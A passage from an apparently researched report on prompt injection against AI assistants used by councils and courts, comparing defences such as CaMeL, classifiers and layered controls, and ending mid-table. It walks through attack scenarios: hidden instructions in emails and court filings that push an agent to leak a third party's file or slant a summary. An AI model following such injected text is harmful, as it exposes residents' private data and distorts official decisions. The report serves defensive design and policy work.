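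System-level defences were more effective. They restrict what the assistant may do, or which information may influence an action, so they do not have to recognise an injection by its wording. Progent, which limits the tools an assistant can use for a given request, kept the success rate of adaptive attacks to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but usually reduced task completion the most. DRIFT also reduced it, with Claude Haiku 4.5 completing 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. The researchers also tested ROPE, a system-level defence that several of them had developed, so that part of the comparison is not independent.

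### Why open-ended requests are riskier

AutoDojo's most useful finding for a public body concerns how much the user's request leaves to an outside document. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three types. Some specify the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying the amount on a bill. The most open-ended ask the assistant to do whatever a document says, such as completing all the tasks on a list.

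On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified requests and 54.2% of the most open-ended ones. Open-ended requests are more vulnerable because the attacker's request does not have to look like a command to a machine. If an official tells the assistant to deal with whatever a letter asks for, the attacker's request can look like an ordinary item in the letter, which the official has already authorised the assistant to act on.

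Training a model to ignore instructions in documents cannot fully prevent prompt injection, because some tasks require following those instructions. An office can avoid part of the risk by wording requests narrowly. "List the dates and amounts in these payslips" gives the document much less influence over what the agent does than "process this claim". But narrow requests sacrifice some of the convenience that leads offices to buy agents, and they can still produce a false answer if injected text distorts the summary.

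Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did not show the same weakness. Attack success against them stayed at or below 11% for all three types of request, mainly because they blocked the harmful action whether or not the request in the document was politely worded.

### Training against attackers that change

Newer training methods try to overcome the narrow range of examples by generating new attacks during training. RETA, a method by He and colleagues, rewards a simulated attacker for successful injections and adds a further reward for using strategies that earlier attacks did not cover. It then trains the assistant's model to reason, after reading each piece of outside text, about whether its next action follows from the user's request. The model therefore has to consider the official's request, which is beyond the attacker's control, along with the document the attacker can change.

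They tested two small open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, against six automated adaptive attacks. Every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75%. Older defences had done much worse on the smaller model. The best adaptive attack on each defence succeeded 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for the best fixed attack.

RETA's figures are promising but rest on few cases. He et al. ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, since running them on all 420 would have cost too much. If each of the six attacks covered all 40 cases, the averages correspond to seven and nine successes out of 240. One more success would raise an individual attack's rate by 2.5 percentage points.

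Yang and colleagues take a similar approach. Their attacker searches for injections that still work against the current model, and they then retrain the model on those injections and repeat the process. This reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. The model also completed the user's task in 83.1% of attacked cases, compared with 60.2% for the best competing defence, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing tasks.

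Both results challenge the view that training offers no real protection against adaptive attackers, but they do not yet overturn it. Each team tested its own method, and several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' tests. The next step would be for outsiders, including skilled people competing for a prize, to attack these models with full knowledge of how they were trained.

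### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Large competitions already do this for commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with 44 scenarios and sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later competition on indirect prompt injection, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer to the user.

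Participants defeated all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability, so an agency should not assume that the most capable model is the safest one for processing claimants' documents.

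For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The increase should have slowed if the attackers had been running out of ideas. Only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers still defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Attacks also worked on models other than the ones they were written for. The researchers tried 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the other models, and between 44% and 81% worked. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past a very resistant model can therefore probably reuse it on whatever model a council has bought.

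The competition made attacking easier than it would usually be in practice, because participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates they measured as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day. They call for defences in the surrounding system as well as better training.

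*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Repeating the competition helps because both attackers and defenders improve. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it in a copy of the scenarios used by Dziemian and colleagues. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In the earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than the automated search. If programs like GPT-Red become widely available, persistent attacks will take much less effort.

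### Rates per attempt and after many attempts

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. The same card can report both a low and an alarming attack success rate for one model, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

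If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, p is 0.047, so the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The reported figures are lower because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are easy for an attacker and others may be nearly impossible. If an attack worked 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt would be 5%, but even after 100 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only about 50% of scenarios.

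*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives Opus 5's single-attempt success rate as 0.2%.

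| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a different test than the other two, so the table does not measure how much Claude improved between versions. In the newer test, Opus 5's rate was less than half the 5.5% recorded for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed that test with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, and it used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If the attacks came from a fixed collection, the results may understate what someone could achieve by revising an attack against Opus 5 itself.

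OpenAI's own tests rank the three versions of GPT-5.6 differently from Anthropic's system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect injection of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's system card, Sol is the most resistant of the three, while 43.9% of attacks succeed against Luna within 15 attempts. Both can be accurate, since the tests use different attacks and settings, but they would lead an agency choosing between Sol and Luna to opposite choices.

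OpenAI also reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, in which the instructions came through the chat. That figure is less relevant to an office that mainly worries about documents sent by strangers.

### How much depends on the setting

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

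The safeguards made a bigger difference for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on the model in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An agency that uses the model through another company's software should ask whether the same safeguards are in place, because the 0.5% rate does not apply without them.

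The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement over earlier models. However, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%, and the test did not cover attacks that nobody had thought of when Anthropic ran it. Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The 2026 results support both claims.

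### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a classifier that catches most attacks can be hard to use, because nearly all the documents it checks contain no attack. Suppose a benefits office receives 5,000 applications a week with about four documents each, or roughly one million documents a year. Suppose also that 100 of those documents contain an attack, and that the classifier flags 90% of them and 1% of the other documents.

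| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with an attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest documents | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, so someone has to go through about 112 alerts to find each attack. The classifier is still informative, since a flagged document is about 90 times as likely to contain an attack as one picked at random.

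The office could manage the workload, since reviewing about 194 alerts a week at five minutes each would take some 16 hours. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder because real attacks are so rare. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the real attacks among the alerts, the office would catch 63 of the original 100.

Blocking flagged documents automatically would remove the need for reviewers, but it would also reject 9,999 honest documents a year. Some would be medical letters or payslips that a claim depends on, and the claimants would not know why the office had not received them. False alarms would also probably be more common for some kinds of document than others. A letter that contains many requests, or one in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data, could be more likely to be flagged.

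Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If the office cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and detection fell to 60%, 60 of about 1,060 alerts would be real, or roughly one in 18. The other 40 attacks would reach the assistant without warning.

These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but attackers can lower it by revising their documents. If they cut it from 90% to 30% at the original threshold, the office's staff would see almost as many alerts as before (10,029 instead of 10,089), although the number of attacks reaching the assistant would have risen from 10 to 70.

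## Limiting what a manipulated system can do

Persistent attackers get past classifiers and trained resistance often enough that some designers now assume the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction, and concentrate on limiting what happens next. David C, writing for the NCSC, recommends this approach. He wants designers to rely more on deterministic controls than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Ordinary software enforces these controls, and no wording in a prompt can change them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) aims to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

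### A request for another resident's file

Suppose a council's housing office has an assistant that reads residents' emails, opens case files, drafts and sends replies, and changes records. A man emails to ask about his housing application and gives a new phone number. Further down, the email includes a passage worded like a routine office request for his former wife's case file. She has moved away, and the file contains her new address. A housing officer tells the assistant to reply with the status of the man's application and update his phone number.

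An unrestricted agent would handle this in a loop, where the model reads the email, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. Everything it has read stays in the prompt, so the passage about the former wife can influence each later choice. The assistant can open her file because the officer can, and it can send email because that is part of its job. Her address therefore stays private only if the model happens to ignore the passage.

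### Giving the model no more power than the sender

David C cites a rule, from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more power than the person whose text it is handling. A council would not let a stranger who emails it use its internal tools, so it should not let a model use them while handling that stranger's email.

To apply this rule, the housing office's software would identify the sender before the model runs, then block any action the sender could not take himself. He is allowed to see his own case and change his own phone number, so the assistant could do both. If it tried to open his former wife's file, the case system would deny access.

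In practice, least privilege often means only that the assistant has the same access as the employee who uses it. That would not protect the former wife, because the officer can open thousands of files. EchoLeak also stayed within the employee's access rights. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit in a booking assistant. Restricting it to the user's rights stops a dishonest user from reading other people's calendars, but leaves it vulnerable to instructions that others have written into events or hotel descriptions.

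The stricter rule makes an assistant much less useful. Its author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cyber security news site. In the housing office, a landlord might write about a tenant, or a neighbour about noise next door. To deal with either message, the officer needs a file that the sender has no right to see, and would have to open it without the assistant's help.

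The rule also depends on knowing who the sender is. A man could forge his former wife's email address and might then get her privileges. The council could make residents sign in before the assistant acts on their messages, but some will always use ordinary email.

### Asking the officer to approve each action

The council could instead keep the assistant's broad access and require the officer to approve each consequential action. Before opening the former wife's file, the assistant would display a confirmation box, and an officer who read it would probably refuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this design for an email assistant and think the burden on users is fairly low on a desktop computer, because they expect to review actions they have asked for. Reviewing them through a voice interface would be much harder.

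Even a careful officer could miss an attack, because injected text can make the model hide data in a reply using invisible characters. It is also hard to tell which actions are safe enough to exempt from approval. An email to a colleague cannot leak data outside the organisation, but an attacker could use one to ask that colleague to approve something or ignore an alert.

Approving requests also becomes a habit. Suppose the office handles 600 emails a day and each requires three approvals: to open a file, change a record and send a reply. At ten seconds each, the 1,800 daily requests would take officers five hours. If one hostile email arrived every 20 working days and produced one harmful request, that request would be one in 36,000. People are bad at finding errors this rare. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, citing research on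 mental fatigue and on privacy notices that annoy people. They did not measure how often this happens with AI agents.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, fixes the possible actions before any model reads the email. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would work as follows in the housing office:

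1. The planning model receives the officer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email.
2. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, opens the sender's case, extracts any new phone number, updates the record, drafts a reply about the application and sends it to the sender.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
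4. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as the phone number, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
5. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values derived from other values carry their labels too.
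6. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the proposed action and the labels and then allows or denies it.

The passage about the former wife reaches only the quarantined model. That model may follow the passage and write that her file should be attached, but it cannot open the file, and the program contains no step that would. Untrusted text therefore cannot add an action to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity.

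A fixed plan does not stop every leak. If the officer had asked the assistant to open whichever case the email was about and reply with its status, the quarantined model would have had to supply the case number. The hidden passage could have made it return the former wife's case number, and the interpreter, following the plan, would have opened her file and sent its status in the reply.

The labels are there for this situation. Let m be the message, r the recipient and R(v) the set of people who may read a value v. A policy for sending email could be

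allow send(m, r) only if r ∈ R(v) for every value v used to produce m

The former wife's details are labelled as readable only by her and the housing staff. The sender is not one of them, so the interpreter does not send the reply.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated assistant tasks, but completes fewer ordinary tasks than less restrictive systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses the two successful injections that Debenedetti and colleagues recorded in their own evaluation of CaMeL. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, and the attacker changed the document, which CaMeL's designers do not claim to prevent. In the other, the benchmark counted the attack as successful only because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

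Other researchers have since run CaMeL's released code. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let through a small number of attacks. These results may not show CaMeL at its best, because a competitor set up the adapted version used in the comparison.

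Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times without an attack, and then added attacks. The attack figures below cover only the runs that finished.

| CaMeL setting | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
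| Policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating planning from reading therefore stopped most of these attacks without any policies. This partly reflects the benchmark, because in 97 of its 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. The policies stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

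The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, but the adaptive ones that Ma and colleagues used rarely succeeded against CaMeL either.

One of the banking tasks shows how an officer could undo the protection. The agent was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. The attacker could then use those tools by changing the file. A housing officer who told the assistant to do whatever the man's email said might likewise turn CaMeL back into something close to an unrestricted agent.

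### Simpler designs and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns and classify CaMeL under the one they call code-then-execute. The other five also restrict what untrusted text can influence, and some are much simpler.

| Pattern | Possible use in the housing office | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model matches a request to one of a few fixed actions and never reads the result | Any request that the developers did not foresee |
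| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads the email | The ability to add a step after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a category or a yes or no | Details that do not fit the categories |
| Dual LLM | A planning model moves text from the email around without reading it | A planner that can respond to what the resident wrote |
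| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps nobody can predict |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the resident's question before the model writes up the result | Answers that reflect the details of the question |

An action-selector would be enough for many of the housing office's emails. When a signed-in resident asked about an application, the software would take the status from the case system and put it into a standard sentence. Nothing in the resident's email could alter that sentence. A complaint about six months of failed repairs would need a more flexible design.

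Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular jobs. They think general-purpose agents running on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. This is an argument against a council buying one assistant that can do everything its staff can do.

### False statements and unfair summaries

Suppose the man also writes, falsely, that his daughter lives with him four nights a week, which would entitle him to a larger flat. The quarantined model extracts the claim correctly, the interpreter labels it as coming from his email, and no policy forbids adding it to his file. CaMeL controls where information goes and what it can trigger, but cannot verify whether it is true.

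The label can still help the officer. The software could display the claim as the applicant's own statement, and a policy could keep it out of the field for confirmed household members until the council had evidence from someone else. This would show the officer that evidence was missing, but a person would still have to judge any evidence that arrived.

Summaries are harder to protect. An officer might ask for a summary of a long dispute about damp that includes emails from the repair contractor. Text hidden in one of those emails could lead the quarantined model to leave out the tenant's photographs or describe her as unreasonable. This involves no forbidden action, so the interpreter has nothing to block. Having a separate model summarise each email would stop the contractor's text from distorting summaries of the tenant's emails, but the contractor could still distort summaries of their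 own.

The man could also manipulate the reply he receives. His email might make the quarantined model write that the council has approved his application. He is entitled to receive information about his own case, so the interpreter sends the message, and he can show it to a prospective landlord. The council would prevent this by using a standard sentence filled in from the case system instead of a freely written reply.

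| Design | Request for the former wife's file | False claim about the daughter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | Blocked only if the model ignores it | Can enter the file as fact | Exposure to both attacks |
| Sender's privileges only | Blocked if the software has identified the sender correctly | Can enter the file as fact | Officers handle other people's files without the assistant |
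| Approval of each action | Blocked if the officer notices | Stopped only if the officer checks it | Constant interruptions |
| CaMeL-type design | Blocked by the plan or by a policy | Can enter the file, with a label showing its source | Fewer completed tasks, and policies to write |

David C says that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A housing office could reasonably accept an occasional clumsy reply about opening hours, but it has much less reason to accept a manipulated summary as the only thing an officer reads before refusing someone a home.

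### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter labelling every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. One involves a step that the program skips. For example, a program might set a marker to "yes", change it to "no" if the former wife's file shows no benefit claim, and email the man if the marker is still "yes". If she does claim benefits, the program skips the change. CaMeL updates labels only for steps that the program runs, so the marker never gets a private label. The email goes out and reveals that she claims benefits.

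The man cannot write this program himself. The planning model would have to produce it from the officer's honest request, which makes the leak much less likely in practice. But because the leak is possible, having the interpreter check every action gives less protection than it seems to. Garby and colleagues also found that repeated retries after a blocked action could leak a secret one piece at a time. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

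Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs. It also lets the planning model specify, before it receives any outside data, that a particular untrusted value may be used in a sensitive action. In the housing office, that value could be the new phone number the officer asked the assistant to copy from the email. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of the 48 ordinary banking runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by changing a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. These results cover one part of AgentDojo and come from the system's developers.

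### Agents that call other agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Suppose the council uses a coordinating agent, a records agent and an email agent, each with CaMeL. The records agent returns case notes that contain a hidden instruction. The coordinator's planning model never reads the notes, but its program pastes them into a message to the email agent. The email agent treats that message as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the hidden instruction as trusted text.

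The researchers built a system like this with GPT-5.2 and made it email details of job applicants to an outside address. They then split communication between agents into two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner cannot read. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with separate channels.

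The small step from 0.2% to zero matters because every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents used this route, and an attacker who knew about it could target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the new version still has the problem with skipped steps.

### Agents that work through a screen

Some older council software may have no interface for other programs, so an agent would have to operate it by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of work. The planning model cannot view the screen, so its program has to include steps for handling pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo.

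The researchers report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. On the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the isolation, a single attempt succeeded 28% of the time. In a benchmark, the successful attempt can be identified afterwards, but a housing office would need its own way to recognise it, and would not want the failed attempts to change a resident's record.

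An attacker can also steer an agent between existing branches of its program. In one test, an advert imitated a cookie notice. The program had a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. Policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click at certain coordinates could save a form, delete it or open a link. If a council can connect its assistant directly to the case system through named actions such as "update phone number", the interpreter can check those actions against its policies.

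### Whether the costs will fall

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, expect it to reduce usefulness less as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This makes sense because most failures came from having to plan before seeing the data, and a better planner anticipates more of what the data will contain.

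However, they ran CaMeL without any policies. In the banking tests, turning the policies on caused most of the loss. A stronger planner can do little when a task requires a forbidden flow of information, and Garby and colleagues quote another team's observation that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Real work may also be less predictable than the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five other defences on more changeable tasks and found that all those running on GPT-4o completed far fewer of them than the undefended model.

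Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an email assistant should rarely need to choose its actions according to untrusted text. That is true of the man's enquiry about his application, but less true of a tenant's letter that starts with a rent query and ends by reporting a gas leak. The program could include a branch for emergencies and pass anything unexpected to an officer, so that the assistant does only the routine part.

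Someone also has to write the policies. The people allowed to read a housing file could include the resident, a representative, a social worker and, for a few details, a landlord. The council's systems may not record all of this in a form that software can check. Part of the preparation is documenting what each tool returns, which Peters-Gill and colleagues describe as modest work that a developer does once. Policies need more upkeep because they must follow changes in the law and in residents' circumstances.

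Nikolaou and colleagues offer some help with this. Their extension uses a model to translate rules from ordinary language into formal logic, then checks the planned program against the rules before it runs. A housing rule might be

Always(record changed ⇒ officer approved)

If the program could break the rule, the checker returns the steps that would break it, and the planning model tries again. The council finds the problem before the assistant has changed half the records. But a person who understands the original rule still has to check the translation, because the software will enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly.

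A written plan could also reduce the number of approvals. Foerster and colleagues point out that staff can inspect the whole plan before it runs. In the example office, approving one plan per email would cut daily requests from 1,800 to 600, and the council could approve plans for common enquiries in advance. But officers would approve each plan before seeing the reply it produces. They would know that the assistant will email the man about his application, but not that the email will tell him he has a flat.

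## The layered controls that public bodies are told to build

A design like CaMeL can stop a hostile email from opening someone else's file, but not from distorting a summary. Official guidance asks public bodies to combine several safeguards, so that a later one may catch what an earlier one misses. One of the most detailed plans is a technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), which the council approved four weeks after the Parauapebas judgment. It proposes measures to the courts but does not oblige them to adopt any.

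### A filing's route through the controls

Suppose a court uses an AI tool to summarise petitions, and a lawyer in an overtime case files a 30-page petition containing two instructions to AI systems. One is in white type on page 12. The other is in ordinary black type in an annex, worded like a remark to a clerk, and plays down the employer's time records.

The first control concerns how text is extracted from files. Ordinary conversion software produces plain text, in which white type looks like any other. CNJ wants the software to also keep the visual details of each passage, including its font size, colour, contrast with the background, position, layer and page. Ideally, a separate system would do the extraction so that the AI tool never receives the raw file.

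With those details, software can separate the text a person would normally see from suspect text, such as tiny type, hidden layers, comments or anything outside the visible page. The tool then summarises the visible text. This removes the instruction on page 12 but not the remark in the annex, because the remark looks normal.

Hidden text is often harmless, however. Scanned documents commonly include an invisible layer of machine-read text that makes them searchable. A court that set aside every hidden layer would flag many legitimate filings and might leave the tool with no text to process. A workable rule would be to compare the hidden layer with the page image and flag only the differences.

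CNJ advises courts to keep suspect text and record where it appeared and why the software set it aside. Silently deleting the text would protect the summary but destroy evidence of an attempted manipulation. CNJ also suggests noting the detection in the case record, with the type of hidden content, what the AI tool did with it, the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The parties can then find out about it, and the judge decides whether to do anything further.

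The model receives the visible text, which is labelled as untrusted data. Like the marking methods that Microsoft tested, the label makes the model less likely to follow the remark in the annex, but the model may still follow it.

For the output, CNJ recommends "response contracts", fixed formats that suit each tool's purpose. A summary would have fields for the main facts, claims, legal grounds, relevant documents, disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a link to the page that supports each statement. Ordinary software can check that the fields are filled and that the pages exist.

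A filter outside the model then checks the output for content that should never appear, such as passwords, sealed information or the tool's own instructions. It can also catch the wrong kind of answer. If a tool that only summarises petitions writes "I find for the claimant", the filter can block the answer or send it for review. Logs record which passages the tool used, what it wrote, who asked and which filters were triggered. Finally, a person reviews the summary.

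### Why filters catch leaks better than slanted summaries

CNJ distinguishes attacks that extract protected information from attacks that change how the tool behaves. Output filters work better against leaks because a court can specify in advance what the tool must not reveal. If a case is under seal, software can search every answer for the case number and the parties' names. An answer that describes a person without naming them may still get through.

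The filter has nothing to search for in a slanted summary. If the remark in the annex works, the summary may mention the time records only briefly, near the end, but all its fields will be filled, its page references will be genuine and it will contain no forbidden phrases. CNJ accepts that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has contaminated it, and calls output filtering necessary but insufficient.

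The fixed format helps a little, because a clerk who knows overtime cases may notice if the time records are missing from the disputed points. Links are less useful, since they do not lead to anything the summary leaves out. A court could also use software to list every document in the file that the summary does not cite. That list would reveal an omitted document, but not one that the summary cites and then plays down.

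### Review that becomes a formality

Human review is central to the plan, but CNJ says it works only when reviewers can see the sources, the suspect passages and the points on which the tool's output is uncertain. Without this support, CNJ warns, review may become "merely formal", especially when there are many cases, and it gives the same warning about untrained reviewers. CNJ offers no measurements, but the warning is consistent with the experiments in which doctors and radiologists accepted wrong advice.

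Even a well-supported reviewer can have too much to check. A clerk who receives 40 summaries a day, each with 12 linked statements, would need eight hours to check every link at a minute each. Checking only the three statements in each summary most likely to decide the case would take two hours. A court that wants real review therefore has to decide which statements matter most and allow time to check them, or the clerk will make that choice under pressure.

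### What comes first, and what courts have done

CNJ does not expect courts to adopt every safeguard at once, because it warns that doing so could strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper. Courts would start with tools that use generative AI to process outside documents. CNJ wants to identify these tools through Sinapses, a national platform where courts would register whether each tool reads outside documents, what filters it has and how it has performed in attack tests. The note groups the safeguards into three levels.

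| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Initial | Documented purpose and data sources, human supervision, logs, basic output controls |
| Recommended | Secure extraction, separation of suspect text, labelling of untrusted data, fixed formats, links to evidence |
| Advanced | Simulated attacks, adaptive tests, checks on retrieval collections, regular security audits |

This order leaves a court at the initial level relying on human review and basic output controls, which CNJ itself considers insufficient. The court lacks the extraction step that would catch the white type on page 12. Checking font colour is fairly simple, so a court could reasonably introduce that check early.

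At least one senior court has responded. STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026) contains the minutes of a committee meeting at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice on 12 August. The committee took note of CNJ's recommendations, and the court's AI unit reported that it was already using its AI computers to analyse prompt injection. The unit had also completed 32 training classes for judges' offices in May and June, so some of this work probably began before the note. The minutes do not describe the analysis or list the controls in use, so they do not show how well the court is protected.

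### What is binding in Britain and Ireland

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles. Its requirements, worded with "shall", apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code. When the code was published, the technology department, DSIT (2025), announced that it would submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard.

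The result was ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has almost the same provisions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* adds that the standard builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline did not bind public agencies, which must follow the standard only if a law, a government policy or a contract requires it. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian version, has been valid since 31 December 2025 and lists no associated directive or regulation. For an agency that buys its AI, the simplest way to apply the standard is probably to write it into the supplier's contract.

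The British government is firmer with its own departments. Its *AI Playbook* (UK government, 2025) says that AI services must comply with the government's Secure by Design principles and Cyber Security Standard, so the obligation comes from general security policy. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Digital Service web page updated two months later, is slightly weaker, saying that services "should" comply with both.

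Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) has published two documents for public bodies. *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the threats, and *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* describes the controls, mostly as questions for managers to answer. The guidelines are advisory, but binding duties come from EU law, including the AI Act's security requirements for high-risk systems, data protection law and the NIS2 directive on the security of essential services. Ireland had not yet written NIS2 into national law when the risk assessment came out.

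| | Brazil's technical note | UK code and ETSI standard | UK AI Playbook | Irish guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
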